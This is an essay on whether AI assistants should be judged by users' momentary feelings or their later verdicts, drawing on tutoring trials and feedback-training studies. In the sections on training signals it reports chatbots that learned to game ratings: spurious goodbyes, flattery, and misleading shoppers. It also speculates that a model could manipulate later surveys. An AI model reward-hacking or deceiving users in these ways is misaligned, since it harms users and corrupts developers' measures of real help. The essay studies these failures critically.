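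Heffner and colleagues chose journaling for comparison because of its record in this research, but they asked about happiness right after each entry, when the effects of writing tend to look worst. The entries were a dozen words long, so the writers probably would not have gained much later either.

If writing doesn't help, Ruth has had four unpleasant evenings for nothing. Discomfort doesn't show that a reply is helping her, so a developer who wants assistants to be candid needs evidence that the discomfort leads to some benefit. Expressive writing is also only a loose parallel, because Pennebaker's volunteers explored their own feelings at their own pace, whereas a machine would be telling Ruth that she had been unfair.

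### When relief comes first

Suppose Ruth writes that she can't stop shaking, or that everyone would be better off without her. None of the views considered here would then give the assistant a good reason to bring up the house. Her distress is intense, so easing it matters a great deal to the experiencing self. She is in no state to weigh a criticism, and if she is in danger, she can make a later judgement only if she survives the night.

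OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training the company's model for these conversations with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In one example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply states plainly that this isn't possible, suggests slow breathing and naming five things they can see, and gives a crisis line number. So even in an emergency, the assistant can calm someone down without agreeing with them. The right wording is less clear, since clinicians judging such replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

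*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts advice by whether it helps someone get through the present moment, set up continuing support, or keep up treatment or a longer-term change. It then compares the advice with how far the person has recovered. Advice can come too early or too late. Suggesting an apology to Ruth might be premature at half past midnight and right by the weekend. If the assistant is still telling her to breathe slowly three weeks later, when she is ready to ring Neil, it is failing her by lagging behind her recovery.

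On an ordinary bad night, the assistant can soothe Ruth, decline to rule on who was to blame, and offer to help her think about Neil in the morning. It can still be candid the next day after soothing her, but that would be awkward if it had told her Neil was to blame. The risk is that she won't come back, or will act before then. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on matters such as relationships after 20-minute conversations. If Ruth says she is about to send Neil a furious message, the assistant should suggest that night that she wait, even if she would rather hear that he deserves it.

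## Hard tutoring that students value later

Owen, a calculus student, has to find the largest rectangular field a farmer can enclose with 120 metres of fence if one side runs along a straight river and needs no fence. He forgets about the river, fences all four sides, and gets a square of 900 square metres. His AI tutor tells him this is wrong. He can't see why, so he asks for the answer.

If $x$ is the side opposite the river and $y$ is each of the other two, the correct equation is $x + 2y = 120$. The area is then $120y - 2y^2$, which is largest when its derivative, $120 - 4y$, is zero. So $y$ is 30, $x$ is 60 and the area is 1,800. The tutor could write all this out, give a hint by asking which sides of the field need a fence, or ask Owen to look at his first equation and try again.

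| Reply | During the session | At its end | After the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Relief | Satisfied, and fairly sure he understands | Disappointed if he can't do a similar problem in the exam |
| A hint | Some annoyance, then pleasure if it works | Pleased if he solved it | Probably glad, if he can now solve such problems |
| Another attempt | Frustration | Annoyed if he is still stuck | Proud if he got there alone, resentful if he never did |

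The first column describes the experiencing self and the other two describe the remembering self, whose judgments can therefore conflict with each other. When the session ends, Owen judges it partly by how it felt and partly by how much he thinks he has learned. An exam can show that he misjudged how much he learned.

### Why good studying can feel like bad studying

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow students down and cause more mistakes during practice, but help them remember and use the material later. One example is interleaving, or mixing topics. If Owen does ten fence problems in a row, he knows before reading the tenth what kind of equation it needs. Mixing them with problems about speeds and volumes makes him choose a method each time, as he will have to in the exam.

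Students tend to avoid such methods. *Reframing Effort to Improve Study Choices* (Fralick, 2021) explains that people judge a way of studying by how easy it feels, so they underestimate interleaving and prefer to study one topic at a time. *Ending on a High Note* (O'Day) says that many also reread their notes instead of testing themselves.

A difficulty is desirable only if it makes Owen do something useful that he can do, perhaps with help. A noisy room makes calculus harder without teaching him any of it, and so does a problem he has no way to solve.

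In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared actual learning with the feeling of learning in a Harvard physics course. After 11 weeks of ordinary teaching, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to a polished lecture and half to an active class, where they worked on problems themselves. The groups swapped for the next class, and both versions covered the same material. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that the two measures were "strongly anticorrelated".

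ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning* lists three reasons the researchers gave for this. Students can easily mistake the smooth flow of a good lecture for understanding. Beginners are poor judges of what they know. Students also may not realise that successful active learning feels like struggling with something hard.

Not all students make this mistake. In a similar trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They had already completed degrees and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own progress. That trial's questions about the "feeling of learning" also covered enjoyment and how effective the instructor was. A low score can therefore reflect both a false belief about learning and an accurate report that the class was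 less fun.

TheScienceBreaker advises teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. That would correct the false belief in a class where the method works, but struggle can also mean that a student is lost. A tutor should have some evidence that Owen is getting closer to the right equation before telling him this.

### Whether students come round by the end of term

Deslauriers told the Gazette that students quickly warm to active learning once they see results, and that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course his group had converted to it. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* adds that students can discover the benefit for themselves over a semester, though they may learn less in the early weeks because the method puts them off.

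Results from other courses are less encouraging. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The students weren't randomly assigned, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Still, a whole course of active learning evidently doesn't guarantee that students will think well of it.

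*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI teaching tools. The researchers invited instructors to design tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions, practice tutors and simulated clients, then randomly assigned classes to start using them at once or a term later. Across 7,200 students, the tools raised scores in exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations. End-of-term ratings of the course or instructor were 0.11 standard deviations lower with the tools, a difference that could be due to chance.

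A developer who looked only at those ratings would have concluded that the tools did nothing. Students don't see what they would have scored without the tools, so a gain of this size is easy for them to miss. But when asked directly, 16 times as many said the AI had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. However, fewer than half of those invited answered the survey, and people who disliked the tools may have been less inclined to respond.

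### Answers or hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) is the best-known comparison of an AI that gives answers with one that gives hints. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher explained a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only books and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which teachers had instructed to give hints instead of answers.

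| | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer. GPT Base was correct only 51% of the time, as the journalist Eric Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and many students copied its mistakes. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, so the study didn't only compare answers with hints. Part of the harm may have come from wrong answers, which current models would rarely give to school maths problems.

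Students in both groups overestimated how well they had done. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, but they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the students with books, but they had done about the same. If a developer had trained a tutor on these impressions, it would have learned to make students feel they were making progress, whether or not they had learned more.

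In Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, the AI was a newer model that had the correct solutions, but people still did worse after losing access to it than people who never had it. In the second of three experiments, 585 adults worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then attempted three more problems without the assistant. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.

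The damage was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done equally well on a test beforehand, but the AI users chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted answers may already have been less willing to make an effort.

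Students can enjoy learning more with an ordinary chatbot and also learn more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI enjoyed the task 13% more and scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test. A week later, without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead. They most often asked the AI to explain concepts. A clear explanation is much of what a student needs to learn about gene editing, but Owen has to learn to set up an equation, and having the equation explained doesn't give him any practice at that.

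### Tutors that students like and learn from

Two of Deslauriers's co-authors later helped build an AI tutor for the same kind of course. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared it with the active classes that had outperformed lectures. Students took one lesson at home with the AI and another in class, and half started with the AI. Their average test score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), and they felt more engaged and motivated with the AI. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that the AI lesson also took them less time.

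The tutor followed the same teaching principles as the class, so its popularity did not come from removing the hard work. The trial covered only two lessons, with a test straight after each, so it doesn't show how much students remembered by the end of the course. But it does show that an effective lesson can also be the one students prefer, so Owen's verdicts can all agree if the tutor is good enough.

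A trial with problems almost identical to Owen's helps explain how. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults who could not write the equation for a fence beside a river. They practised on three other fence problems, including one with a gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, a second also saw an explanation, and a third saw both of these and an explanation of their own mistake. The rest chatted with an AI tutor, which asked questions that led towards the equation and gave the answer if they still didn't have it after six replies.

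The researchers expected the questioning to take longer, feel like more of a burden and teach no more than the explanations. It did take nearly twice as long, at 13.3 minutes compared with about 7. But on questions like those they had practised, people in the chat scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read explanations, though the result only just reached statistical significance and didn't extend to other kinds of fence. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating. With the tutor's help they corrected 64% of their mistakes, and those who corrected more of them reported less frustration. (Explanations, meanwhile, earned better ratings than the bare equation without reliably teaching people more.)

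Questioning may still have caused more frustration in total. Asher and colleagues asked students about their frustration after the session, so the answers reflect the remembering self, and many of the chats ended with a success. Suppose questioning felt like −1 per minute on average for 13.3 minutes, and explanations felt like −1.5 per minute for 7 minutes. Questioning would be milder from minute to minute but worse in total for the experiencing self, at −13.3 compared with −10.5, unless the extra learning prevented some unpleasantness later.

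People also don't always find questions less frustrating than direct help. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, had 131 adults do three programming tasks, each with a different AI tutor. One gave whatever help they asked for, and one only asked questions. The third, an adaptive tutor, asked questions first, gave more help each time the person failed to make use of it, and returned to light hints once the person had dealt with the difficulty. Average frustration, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 with the tutor that gave help on request, 2.73 with the one that only asked questions, and 2.44 with the adaptive one. Learners gave up and received the whole answer in one in six sessions with the questioning tutor, compared with one in sixteen with the adaptive tutor. The study did not test what people had learned, so it does not show whether the more frustrating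 tutors taught them more.

Under the adaptive method, the tutor would start by pointing Owen to his equation. If that didn't help, it would ask which sides need a fence. Next it might describe a field against a barn wall and ask how much fence that would take. If he was still stuck, it would give him the equation and leave him to find the largest area himself. He would lose the chance to work out one step, but he wouldn't spend the evening on it.

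Human tutors seem to make similar adjustments. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted for pupils. Of the tutors' changes, 44% adjusted the pace of the conversation to avoid frustrating the pupil. One tutor said that frustrated students often "lost complete interest in the question".

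A tutor that withholds answers can't teach students who stop using it. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach rather than give answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Almost every student tried it, but few had a real mathematical conversation with it, and the gains were about the same as from practice exercises without AI. According to a summary on EdWorkingPapers, students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers.

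Yet students say they want a tutor of this kind. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, only 3% wanted a tutor to give them the correct answer directly, and more than half of those who commented said it never should. But they were describing tutors in general, and Owen is stuck on a particular problem at ten in the evening. His request for the answer is evidence of how he feels now, though the survey is better evidence of how he would like to study. The tutor could ask him at the start of term which kind of help he wants and remind him of his reply when he gets stuck, but he may still have a good reason to want something different. For example, in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), students preparing for an exam under severe time pressure resisted question sequences they couldn't skip.

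### Finishing with easier problems

A tutor can also change how Owen remembers a session without making the hard part easier. In 2010, the psychologist Bridgid Finn adapted the cold-water experiment to studying. People studied a list of very difficult Spanish words and a longer list that had the same number of these, followed by some moderately difficult words. When choosing which list to repeat, they tended to prefer the longer one.

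Finn and Miele's *Hitting a High Note on Math Tests* (2016) found the same with maths. Students took a short, difficult test and a longer one that added some moderately difficult problems, most of which they could solve. According to 1Cademy's summary, they preferred the longer test and chose to repeat it. Lai, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) found that easier tasks at the end of a sequence make the whole sequence seem less difficult, and that people may then be more satisfied, persist longer and do more.

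Suppose Owen does four hard problems, each taking 10 minutes at −4 per minute. The total is −160 and the peak-end score is −4. Adding two easier problems at the end, each taking 5 minutes at −1 per minute, would make his evening slightly worse overall, with a total of −170, but he would remember it more favorably because the peak-end score would rise to −2.5.

These choices are harder to call mistaken than the choice of more cold water, because students might reasonably prefer a test on which they get some questions right, and moderately difficult problems can teach them something. The peak-end rule may also be the wrong explanation. Tech & Learning's *The Remembered Success Effect* says that extra successes also work at the start of a session, which the rule ignores. Students may be judging the session by how often they succeeded.

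Whether this is manipulation depends partly on what Owen comes to believe. If the last two problems use the method he has just learned, he can correctly conclude from solving them that he can now do something he couldn't an hour ago, which is a good reason to come back tomorrow. If the tutor picks problems he could have done last year, he may leave with a false idea of how ready he is for the exam. The tutor could avoid this by telling him which problems are at the exam's level.

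The tutor should also be willing to tell Owen why it ends with easier problems, even if knowing weakens the effect. If he wants to pass calculus but dreads each session, he has reason to welcome an ending that makes the next one easier to start. But the company could use the same extra ten minutes to keep him subscribed to a tutor that isn't teaching him anything, which he would have no reason to welcome. To tell the difference, the company would need to check whether students who come back are learning.

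### Three ways to value a struggle

When a student says in June that she is glad her tutor was hard on her, she could mean several things.

She may just remember the tutoring more fondly because the frustration has faded. A developer can learn very little from that memory about whether the tutor taught her well, because a couple of easy problems at the end could have produced the same memory.

The student's later verdict is better informed than the one she gave on the night of the session, because she may since have seen the benefit, for instance by solving an unfamiliar problem in the exam. She knows that she worked hard and passed, but she doesn't know whether she would have passed with an easier tutor. A trial can test this by comparing her with similar students who had an easier tutor.

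Or she may be proud of having worked it out herself. By Kauppinen's formula, her pride is justified because she earned the success. But people can also be proud of wasted effort. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated its very dull discussion more highly than women who got in easily. A student's pride is therefore not enough to justify hard tutoring, since a tutor could also produce it by making calculus needlessly difficult.

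A student might remember her tutoring sessions as miserable and take no pride in them, yet be glad she passed. A developer who asks her only "Was the tutor worth it?" can't tell which of these feelings the answer reflects. It would be better to ask how the sessions felt, ask separately whether she is glad she worked the problems out herself, and test what she learned by giving her a problem to solve.

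### The student who never comes round

Suppose Owen fails the course, or passes and never uses calculus again. Ten years later he still thinks the evenings with the tutor were tedious and pointless.

He may be wrong about that. If the course got him into a degree he enjoyed, his experiencing self benefited, whether or not he credits the tutor. But if nothing good came of it, a hedonist has to count the boredom as a loss. The life satisfaction theory gives the same result unless he cared about mastering difficult things, and by his own account he didn't. On the narrative view, the struggle could still gain some value by contributing to a later success, but it doesn't have value just because other struggles often lead to success.

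A choice that turns out to be a loss can still have been a reasonable risk. If 100 students like Owen each give up 20 points of total utility over the term because the tutor withholds answers, and 25 of them later gain 120 points each, the group gains 3,000 points and loses 2,000. The policy is worth it on average, but 75 students end up 20 points worse off, and the other students' gains don't compensate them.

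The tutor therefore has a reason to find out early which students are likely to benefit, and to minimize discomfort for the rest. It should cut boredom first, since the research on desirable difficulties supports making Owen choose a method or recall a rule, but not making him copy out the same kind of fence problem twenty times. Some students may also find hard tutoring more unpleasant than others do. Jenifer, Rozek and colleagues, in *Effort(Less) Exam Preparation*, found that students who were more anxious about maths were more likely to avoid effortful ways of studying for it. For them, an hour of hard problems may involve dread as well as effort, and the tutor might have to start with problems they can solve.

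Owen's aims also matter. If he needs calculus for the engineering degree he has chosen, the tutor can point this out when he asks for the answer and offer a hint first. If he is taking a compulsory course that he will drop in June, and has told the tutor he only wants to understand the solution well enough to move on, his future gratitude is too uncertain to justify refusing him.

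## Training an assistant on either self's verdict

A tutor can adapt to Owen's aims during a session, but most of its behavior comes from training, which requires a score. The developer could collect one after every reply, at the end of the conversation or several weeks later, or could occasionally ask users how satisfied they are with their lives. The later users answer, the more they know about what the assistant did for them, but the harder it is to tell which reply helped.

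| Signal | Self it samples | Cost | Tracing credit to one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction or inferred mood after each reply | Roughly the experiencing self | Low, but few people react | Easy |
| Rating at the end of the conversation | The remembering self, minutes later | Low | Hard in a long conversation |
| Survey weeks later | The remembering self, who may now know the outcome | High, because many people won't answer | Very hard |
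| Life satisfaction | The remembering self, judging a whole life | High, and it takes months | Close to impossible |

A model can learn to raise any of these scores without helping anyone.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so collecting the 100,000 examples they used would take roughly 100 million replies. They built a model that predicts the chance of a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

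| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Because people often give a heart as they leave, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. So the chatbot learned, in part, to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving. The version with the largest weight said it repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

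The replies also became more cheerful, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one comparison, a user says their day is going badly, and both replies offer to listen. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the one more likely to earn a heart ends by saying that tough times are temporary and offering a list of resources. Ruth might well have given the second reply a heart and gone to bed without mentioning Neil.

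A heart is therefore a less direct sample of the experiencing self than it seems. It belongs to a single reply, but someone who gives it at the end of a conversation may be thanking the chatbot for all of it. A heart also doesn't show that the reply was true. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. If a developer used its predictions alone, training could reward the chatbot for comforting people with falsehoods. It would also reward flattery, since people in the experiments on flattering advice gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side.

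Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who give more of them tend to stay longer. When the share of the chatbot's first-day replies that a user hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But people who like a chatbot will both give it hearts and come back to it, so this doesn't show that training for hearts makes anyone return. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the researchers' predicted changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes, but they warn that longer-term outcomes, such as whether a user stays, can be much harder to predict.

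Since so few people react, a developer might instead infer their satisfaction from the conversation. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* compares automated judges' scores with the ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies while planning things like trips and presents. The best judge, which had notes on what each person had liked before, produced scores that correlated with their ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.19 for a general-purpose judge without notes. Even the best judge explained only about 13% of the variation in ratings, so a model trained on its scores would mostly learn preferences specific to the judge.

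The developer also has to decide how to combine the scores of separate replies. Suppose a user's pleasure in each of ten replies scores 3 points. Twenty more replies at 1 point each would raise the sum from 30 to 50 but lower the average from 3 to about 1.7. A model trained to raise the sum would keep people talking, and one trained to raise the average would stop at the best moment. The sum is closer to total utility, but it covers only the conversation. It leaves out the week that Ruth spends quarrelling with Neil, and whatever else she could have done with the extra time.

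### The last impression

Amazon's Alexa Prize is a competition for chatbots that make conversation. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry whose users often had trouble ending the conversation. The rules required the chatbot to stop immediately if Amazon's software recognised that a user wanted to stop. For cases the software missed, the team added a script in which the chatbot asked whether the user would like to stop and exchanged a few pleasantries. Users rated conversations that ended with this goodbye 11% higher than those that ended abruptly.

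Larionov and colleagues suggest that the pleasant ending changed how people saw the whole conversation. They found no other difference between the two groups, but they hadn't assigned users at random, and the ending depended on how a person tried to leave. Someone who snapped "Stop!" was probably more likely to trigger Amazon's software, and may already have been annoyed. Mood had a large effect on these ratings, since users who said at the start that they felt great later rated the conversation more than 1.4 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who said they were unhappy.

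A randomised trial with the same result would show that goodbyes raise ratings, but not that a pleasant ending distorts people's memory of the rest of the conversation. Being cut off is a real fault, and users may be right to give a conversation a lower rating for it.

A model trained on ratings given at the end of a conversation will probably still learn to end in ways that raise its ratings. It might learn to close with a compliment, or with a list of everything it has just done for the user. To detect this, the developer could ask a random half of users for their rating just before the closing message and the other half just after it. If the second group gave much higher ratings, the developer could train on the first group's ratings instead.

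This wouldn't solve the problem of credit. If Ruth gives 9 out of 10 to a conversation with 15 replies, she may be rating the one that persuaded her not to message Neil that night. Simple training methods would reward all 15. With enough conversations, the developer can look for the kinds of reply that tend to come before high ratings, but a kind that matters in only a few conversations will be hard to find.

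### Finding out what happened

A survey six weeks later would let Ruth take into account whether she and Neil made up, but it would take longer and collect incomplete data. The browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested produced only 71 pairs of ratings, and people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't.

The method in *RLHS*, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues proceed as follows:

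1. A customer asks a chatbot about some products.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer learns the outcome and says which of two chatbots gave the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the customer has to guess the outcome. In the training experiments, a large language model both played the customer and simulated the outcomes, producing 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task. To check the simulated customer's judgments against those of people, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations. The majority agreed with the simulated customer on all ten.

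The customer's guess is a problem because the chatbot can influence it. Let $U(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ is for the customer. The two methods reward the chatbot according to

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation and $p$ is what the simulator predicts without having seen it. Suppose a television is worth +1 to the customer if it has the right resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the chance that it does is 20%. Buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so an honest chatbot would talk the customer out of it, for a score of 0. A chatbot that claims to be certain about the resolution scores +1 on immediate feedback, because the customer believes it. With hindsight it scores −0.6, and honesty pays. If the simulator wrongly put the chance at 40%, the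 lie would still score only −0.2. The simulator can be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it wrong by lying to the customer.

In the shopping task, the chatbot has information on eight features of each of three products. The customer needs one particular feature but doesn't know which products have it. Liang and colleagues call the value of the customer's decision its true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores about 0.77.

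The table gives results for one of the chatbots, a small model called Llama 2, with the customers' ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customers' rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from a large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers' ratings rose throughout training while their true utility fell. By the end, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off leaving the shop. Ratings and true utility diverged in the same way when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Training with hindsight also made models more truthful on general tests unrelated to shopping, whereas training on immediate feedback tended to make them slightly less truthful.

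The 200 people in the human study gave the two chatbots almost the same ratings at first, but those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fared much worse. The true utility of their decisions averaged −0.16, compared with 0.43 for the other group. Liang and colleagues also let buyers return their purchase, and by this measure 64% of the first group regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the second. People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well they had done only in the second group. The participants chose from a few set questions and had no money of their own at stake, but these limitations seem unlikely to explain the difference because they applied equally to both groups.

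The study supports trusting a later judgement when the person making it knows more. It is not evidence for trusting memory, because the participants had hardly any time to forget anything between their two ratings.

The mathematics in the paper is even further from the remembering self. It assumes a judge who tends to prefer whichever chatbot leads to the larger sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the judge has seen $N$ steps of what follows, her estimate of the difference between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

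$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards possible in one step. Suppose each week is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 90% as much as the week before. A judge who has seen none of the following weeks could be wrong by up to 9 points, and one who has seen 20 of them by about 1.1. A judge who adds up weeks in this way has no duration neglect, so someone who sides with the experiencing self could adopt the theory as it stands and let the rewards be feelings.

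Liang and colleagues also report a failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, as cheaply as possible. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. Hindsight about that purchase would give her no reason to complain, because the racks were adjustable and she would not learn about the cheaper model. Users of a real assistant are usually in the same position. A woman who takes a job on its advice finds out what that job is like, but not what the one she turned down would have been like.

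Many outcomes are also much harder to simulate than a dishwasher. Developers can check a specification to see whether the racks are adjustable, but they have no comparable source for how Neil will take an apology. If the simulated brothers forgive too easily, the assistant will learn to recommend apologies too often, and it will give Ruth bad advice even though it has no incentive to deceive her.

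### Pleasing stories

A real survey weeks later has a different weakness because the assistant may still be talking to the user in the meantime. A model trained to raise her rating could learn to remind her of its successes shortly before the survey, or to describe a muddled month as one in which she grew. It might also learn to discourage her from checking whether its advice had worked.

This leads to an objection to using the remembering self as the standard at all. If what matters is the story people tell about their lives, a false story that pleases them seems as good as a true one. Changing what Ruth believes about the past month would help her as much as changing what happened in it. Misleading her would harm her only if it eventually made the story worse, for example by leading her into a bad decision she couldn't explain away.

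Defenders of life satisfaction and of the narrative view have answers to this objection. Sumner gives no authority to a judgement that rests on ignorance or manipulation, and Kauppinen holds that the value lies in what actually happened. But a developer can't tell from a survey alone whether those conditions are met, because a 9 from a misled user looks the same as any other 9. The objection is therefore stronger against using later ratings as a training target than against either theory.

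The experiencing self's verdict is somewhat harder to manipulate. An assistant can improve an accurate record of how someone felt over six weeks only by making some of that time feel better, whereas one well-timed message may be enough to improve a single rating at the end. But false praise could still improve the record, since it would also make the weeks feel better for the woman with the bad novel.

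Questions about life satisfaction leave even more room for this. The assistant could raise the nurse's score by persuading her to give up medicine, and the new score wouldn't show whether the persuasion was legitimate. The same is true of any change in a user's values. The score is also nearly useless for training individual replies, since a user may read thousands of them between surveys.

It could still help a company choose between two versions of an assistant. Suppose one version raises average life satisfaction by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about

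$$\frac{16 \times 2^2}{0.05^2} = 25{,}600$$

people using each version. A company with many millions of users could manage that. It would have to assign people to versions at random and keep them there for months, and it would learn which version was better without learning why.

### What the companies say they want

Developers' public statements mix several of these standards. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The company says it changed how it uses feedback after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering, and that it is working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

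Whether people have done what they came for depends on outcomes, so measuring it favours neither self. But if OpenAI asks users at the end of a conversation, it gets their guess, and the shoppers guessed wrong. Returning is a choice, so return rates measure decision utility. That can rise while people enjoy the conversations less, as it did for some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing, but this is true only to the extent that people can tell whether they have been helped.

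OpenAI also uses a test that involves neither of the user's selves, asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support. Someone who loves Ruth might notice that she was becoming isolated when she didn't, but might also disapprove of choices that are hers to make. OpenAI seems to recognise this danger in the same statement. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, it wants ChatGPT to help her think it through and leave the answer to her.

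OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Faithfulness to intent doesn't by itself decide between the selves, because Owen's goal in September of learning calculus and his goal tonight of finishing his homework are both intentions.

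*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

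This standard is closer to Suikkanen's adviser than to any survey, because it concerns what the user would think, even if she never thinks it. It has one advantage over a rating, which is that sending Ruth a flattering summary of her month might change what she says about Claude, but not what she would say if she knew what the summary left out. However, nobody can observe what she would say, so somebody has to estimate it, and Plant's question about why a hypothetical self should have authority applies to the estimate too.

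Askell and colleagues also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off and to feel in general that Claude has been good for their lives. People actually give both verdicts, the first at the end of a conversation and the second over a longer period, and an assistant could influence either with a staged ending or a pleasing story. The constitution addresses this mainly by limiting how Claude may earn a favorable verdict. Claude should not tell even white lies or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

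One of its examples is a person whose pet died of a preventable illness, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude may point out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear at the time, and that grief reflects how much the person cared, but it shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. Such a reply shapes how the owner will remember the death through what it emphasises. It seems permissible because the owner can accept all of it and still know that the illness was preventable. If they came away thinking that no vet could have caught it, the reply would have misled them, however carefully Claude had worded it.

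### Asking more than once

Since every signal has a weakness, a developer might combine several. Han and colleagues did this with fixed weights, and suggest a stricter rule that would count hearts only when a reply is helpful enough. Suppose one reply scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for hearts, and another scores 5 and 10. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the second reply wins, 6.5 to 6.2. If hearts count only for replies with a helpfulness score of at least 7, the first wins, 6.2 to 3.5.

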